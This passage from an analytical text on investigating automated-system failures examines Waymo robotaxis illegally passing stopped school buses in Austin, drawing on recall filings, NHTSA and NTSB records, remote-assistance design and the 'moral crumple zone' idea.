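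| Did a test cover the case? | A dated list of tests with conditions and results, and every design change since | Testing |
| What had each party been told? | Requirements, disclosed limits, messages, training, and the screen the operator saw | Warning |
| Which single correction would have prevented the harm? | A simulator that can replay the recording with one thing changed | Which of these failures mattered, and who could have acted |

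The order matters because each answer narrows the next question. If the camera never registered a bus, there is little point in arguing about the rule for buses. If the software labelled the bus correctly, a better camera would not have helped.

Some of these records disappear quickly, because machines overwrite their logs and updates replace the software that was running. The investigator should secure them before interviewing anyone. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, is a good model. The agency asks for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after it, matched with the software's planned path and its predictions for nearby road users. It also requests every related test, the reason for every related design change since March 2020, and all video of any remote assistance. It asks how many times each car has encountered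 a stopped school bus, because that figure is needed to convert a count of violations into a rate.

Often, any one of several corrections might have prevented an incident. In the Tempe crash, either better prediction rules or an attentive operator might have saved the pedestrian. The investigator should list every such correction, then ask who could have made it, what it would have cost and what that party knew at the time.

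### Robotaxis and school buses in Austin

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good case for trying out the procedure because the company, a school district and two federal agencies have produced documents about it. An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers approaching a bus with these signals on must stop and stay stopped.

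The dates below come mainly from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025); *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from lawyers for the Austin school district (Austin ISD); and *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of one incident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

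| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School starts in Austin. By 14 November, cameras on the district's buses have recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars |
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software version that it later recalls. It reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on before the stop arm is back in. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
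| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a car drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a software remedy in all affected cars |
| 20 November | The district reports the 19 violations and demands that Waymo stop driving at the hours when its buses run |
| 1 December | A car passes a bus that has had its red lights flashing for nearly a minute |
| 5 to 10 December | Waymo announces a recall of 3,067 vehicles and files the report |
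| Early December | Waymo spends a day collecting data with the district's buses |
| 11, 12 and 19 December | Cameras record three more violations |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant wrongly tells a car that a bus's signals are not active, and the car passes it |
| 14 January | A car passes a bus on a special-needs route |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate |

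Austin ISD could easily have missed the early violations. Its bus drivers had reported none of them, and the district found them by reviewing its camera footage after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

News reports give Austin totals of 19, 20, 23 and 24, but these are mostly the same running count, taken on different dates. The letter of 20 November listed 19 incidents, the last of them on 14 November according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The 1 December incident described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* brings the total to 20. The three December videos listed in Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* bring it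 to 23, and the 12 January incident brings it to 24. The 14 January incident would be the 25th.

Education Week (2026) gives 23 when the NTSB opened its case, so that figure was probably a few weeks old. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, still gave 19 in November 2026. Its figure of six for Atlanta also looks out of date, since Education Week had already reported nine.

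NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. The Austin list alone can't account for this, because 19 of its 25 cases came earlier. If the agency counted all 19, it must also know of at least 20 later incidents, and the dates above cover only six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the agency's filing, reports that the total is confidential. It also points out that opening a query doesn't mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

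### Waymo's reply

The Independent quotes Waymo as saying that its cars have "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human drivers and that it had seen "material improvement" since the software update. In November 2026 the company said it had received no school-bus citations since March.

The injury record is good evidence that the cars are generally safe around pedestrians, and no published account of the bus incidents describes a collision. Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 such violations a year. But the injury record covers all of Waymo's driving, and encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of that. In one of the 19 recorded violations, a student was still in the road when the car drove on.

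The claim of improvement by January is hard to confirm from the public counts. The district had been recording about 1.5 violations a week. It then recorded six between 17 November and 14 January, a period with about five and a half weeks of school after excluding holidays. The old rate would have produced about eight violations in that time, and even if the rate had not changed, six or fewer would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

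The statement about citations is more impressive. If Austin's cameras had kept recording about one violation a week, the chance of ten school weeks without any would be roughly one in 20,000. So if Waymo's statement is complete, something probably changed after the winter. Such a change would also fit NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. It would suggest that the November remedy was not enough by itself. However, citations can undercount violations, since Waymo's first known case, on 22 September, did not lead to a citation.

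### A rule that made stopped cars move

Waymo's recall report explains the early cases. The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. The August software changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

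Waymo's explanation is strong evidence of a translation failure. Staying stopped for a bus with active signals and getting out of the way are both sensible goals, but the software prioritized the wrong one when they conflicted. The remedy gives priority to staying stopped. Waymo gave this explanation in a legal filing that admits a defect, so there is little reason to doubt it for the cases it covers.

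The behaviour described in the recall report may not account for all of the district's 19 violations. Waymo connects only 12 citations to it, all from 25 September or later. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's violations would have no published explanation. The district's transport director also told Ekbatani that some cars had not stopped at all, but the recall report describes cars that were stopped or stopping. A sensing failure could explain some of these cases, but outsiders would need the cars' logs to check.

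Testing probably failed as well. The rule about priority vehicles was older than the August update, so this was the kind of fault regression tests are meant to catch. A simulated bus that kept its stop arm out for a minute would have had a good chance of revealing it. It isn't publicly known whether Waymo had such a test, or whether the software passed it because the simulated traffic was too simple. Waymo says it validated the remedy before installing it, but the report doesn't describe how.

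The day of data collection came after the remedy. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and the work lasted four hours. Waymo described the purpose as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", so it may not have been a test of the remedy at all. It would have been a weak one. Suppose the cars made 60 approaches between them and the software went wrong once in every hundred. The chance of seeing even one failure would be

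1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup> ≈ 45%.

The evidence for an early warning failure is slight. According to the district, Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it that software updates were in place. The district then counted five more violations and concluded that the updates weren't working. But all five happened by 14 November, and Waymo didn't finish installing the remedy until 17 November, so some cars may still have been running the old software. The district would have known what to expect if it had been given the completion date, but it is unclear whether the letter included it.

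### What the remote assistant could see

At about 7:55 on the clear, dry morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was heading east on an undivided road. A school bus had stopped on the other side, facing west, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo car.

The Waymo car's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, and the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

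The assistant is an end-user who has to rely on what the system displays. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants answer particular requests rather than monitor cars continuously, and that about 70 are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000. This assistant had therefore probably not seen the bus pull up. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the arrangement, says that the operators see camera feeds and sensor data. The NTSB's account doesn't describe what the assistant was shown in this case, so it is unknown whether the stop arms were visible, whether a passing car hid them, and how long the assistant looked.

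The question itself may have caused trouble. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, and the account doesn't mention a way to answer "I can't tell". If the assistant saw the other cars driving past, that may also have suggested the bus wasn't loading children.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on remote assistance at seven companies, asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence or received outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The licence problem concerns Waymo's overseas staff, and this assistant was in Michigan. The typical delay from a car to Waymo's American centres is 0.15 seconds, and the stop arms were out the whole time. The report is more persuasive when it asks why the car followed the assistant's advice, since all seven companies had said that their software would ignore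 dangerous advice.

There is much less public evidence on this incident than on the earlier ones. The question suggests that the software had low confidence in its reading of the bus's signals in daylight, which would be a sensing failure. Waymo's interest in light patterns a month earlier also suggests this. But the software may send this question at every bus, whatever its confidence, which only the log would show.

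A translation failure seems likely, because one person's wrong answer was enough to send the car past a bus. It is not known what evidence the software would have needed to reject the answer, whether Waymo had tested how its cars respond to wrong advice, or whether Waymo had told the assistant that "No" would make the car go. In its letter, written before the incident, NHTSA asked how Waymo designs and changes the assistants' interface.

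### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, people blame the nearest operator, who may have had little control over it, and the technology and its makers escape much of the criticism. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed the operators. A light in the control room had led them to believe that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

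Two cases already described show traces of this. The Vincennes inquiry concentrated on the ship's captain, and in the Tempe case prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

The Austin assistant fits part of Elish's description. The wrong answer is the most obvious human mistake, and the assistant had no control over the wording of the question, the camera angle or what the car did next. But the assistant did have some power, since a "Yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was. The assistant also hasn't ended up with the blame so far. The NTSB is still investigating every aspect of the incident, and Senator Markey's report mostly criticizes the companies. The assistant could still become a moral crumple zone if the final explanation is only "human error".

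That explanation would be poor because it covers only one incident. Waymo's account of the early cases doesn't mention remote assistants. Acting on that explanation would also do little to prevent the next incident. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 questions about buses a year and assistants answer 99% of them correctly. If every mistake makes a car go, ten cars a year will pass a bus illegally. Dismissing whoever made the latest mistake will barely change that number. Making the car wait until two assistants agreed would cut it to 0.1 a year if their mistakes were independent, but both would be looking at the same picture and could make the same mistake. The companies all refused to tell Markey's office how often assistants help, so nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real numbers.

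Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, criticises the comparison of remote assistance to phoning a friend. In slides from 2026, Koopman notes that a person who asks for help is still accountable. A car can't be held accountable, so the company that designed the exchange has to answer for it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman also suggests that a car could count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help. That would recognise how much depends on the remote assistant. But it could make the crumple zone worse, because the assistant might take on a supervising driver's duties without a driver's view of the road.

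Elish's idea shouldn't excuse every operator. An operator who had a clear picture, a plain question and enough time, but still answered carelessly, would deserve some of the blame.

### Causes inside the organisation

Investigators who clear the operator can still stop too early, at the faulty line of code. In a study of the Tempe crash, Macrae tries to avoid this by reanalysing the public investigation reports for causes in how people had organised the work. The study sorts these causes into five groups: structural (roughly, how people and machines share control), organisational (how the company manages the work), technological (how engineers design the technology), epistemic (what people know or fail to find out) and cultural (which habits they come to accept).

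Causes in different groups can make each other worse. For example, Uber's decision to cut its crews to one person made any software fault more dangerous. The study covers one accident and depends on what official investigators chose to record, so it can suggest where to look for causes but can't show how common each one is.

In the Waymo case, the epistemic causes are the easiest to see. The district had video of the violations but didn't know it, and Waymo had the cars' logs. Their information was combined only after a television station in Atlanta broadcast a video of a similar incident.

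Waymo repaired the software fairly quickly, finishing the last installation eight weeks after the first known case. Its decision to keep driving is more debatable. The district had asked it to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed to ask whether Waymo had complied (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company would not suspend service because it believed the software fixes were sufficient.

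Stopping at those hours would have prevented the incident of 12 January without anyone first having to diagnose the failure. It would also have moved some passengers into cars with human drivers, who injure more pedestrians according to Waymo's figures, and this is a serious argument against a long suspension. But a narrower limit, such as avoiding streets with bus stops at pick-up times, might have given most of the protection while moving far fewer passengers into those cars.

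Waymo's recall report also says that, before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. That comparison helps in judging how urgent a problem is, but it is a weak reason to tolerate a violation, since a car that has already stopped can usually stay where it is.

### Overlapping categories and hindsight

Any of four corrections might have prevented the incident of 12 January, and each puts it in a different category:

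| Correction | Failure it implies |
|---|---|
| A detector that recognises active bus signals with confidence | Sensing |
| A rule that keeps the car stopped unless its own sensors agree that the signals are off | Translation |
| Trials in which assistants sometimes give the wrong answer | Testing |
| A screen that shows the stop arms clearly and explains what "No" will do | Warning |

The choice of category therefore depends partly on which correction the investigator has in mind. Here the choice makes little difference to who is responsible to outsiders, because Waymo both developed and operates the system. If one company had supplied the detector and another had designed the assistants' screen, the choice could determine which company pays.

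The rule looks like the best way to prevent further incidents because it protects against wrong answers whatever their cause and doesn't rely on anyone's attention. It would need an exception for a broken-down bus whose lights stay on, perhaps after a second assistant has checked.

Hindsight makes the choice harder. Anyone who reads about the incident already knows that the stop arms were out, so the assistant's "No" looks careless. A missing test also looks obvious afterwards, because people easily forget the thousands of other tests that nobody ran and whose absence went unnoticed. Later events can also make the choice harder. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that on the day of its latest freeway recall Waymo issued another, because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. These failures resemble the school bus cases,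 but the similarity alone isn't evidence of a common cause.

Investigators can reduce the effect of hindsight by hiding the outcome. They could place the picture and question from 12 January among 50 ordinary requests and give them all to 20 other assistants. If several also answered "No", the picture or the question would be the main problem. If all 20 answered "Yes", an individual mistake would be more likely. Engineers who hadn't heard of the incident could write a list of school bus tests from the requirements, to show whether a reasonable developer would have included the missing one. NHTSA could ask Waymo for the pictures as part of its new query, which is supposed to determine what caused the incidents after the remedy.
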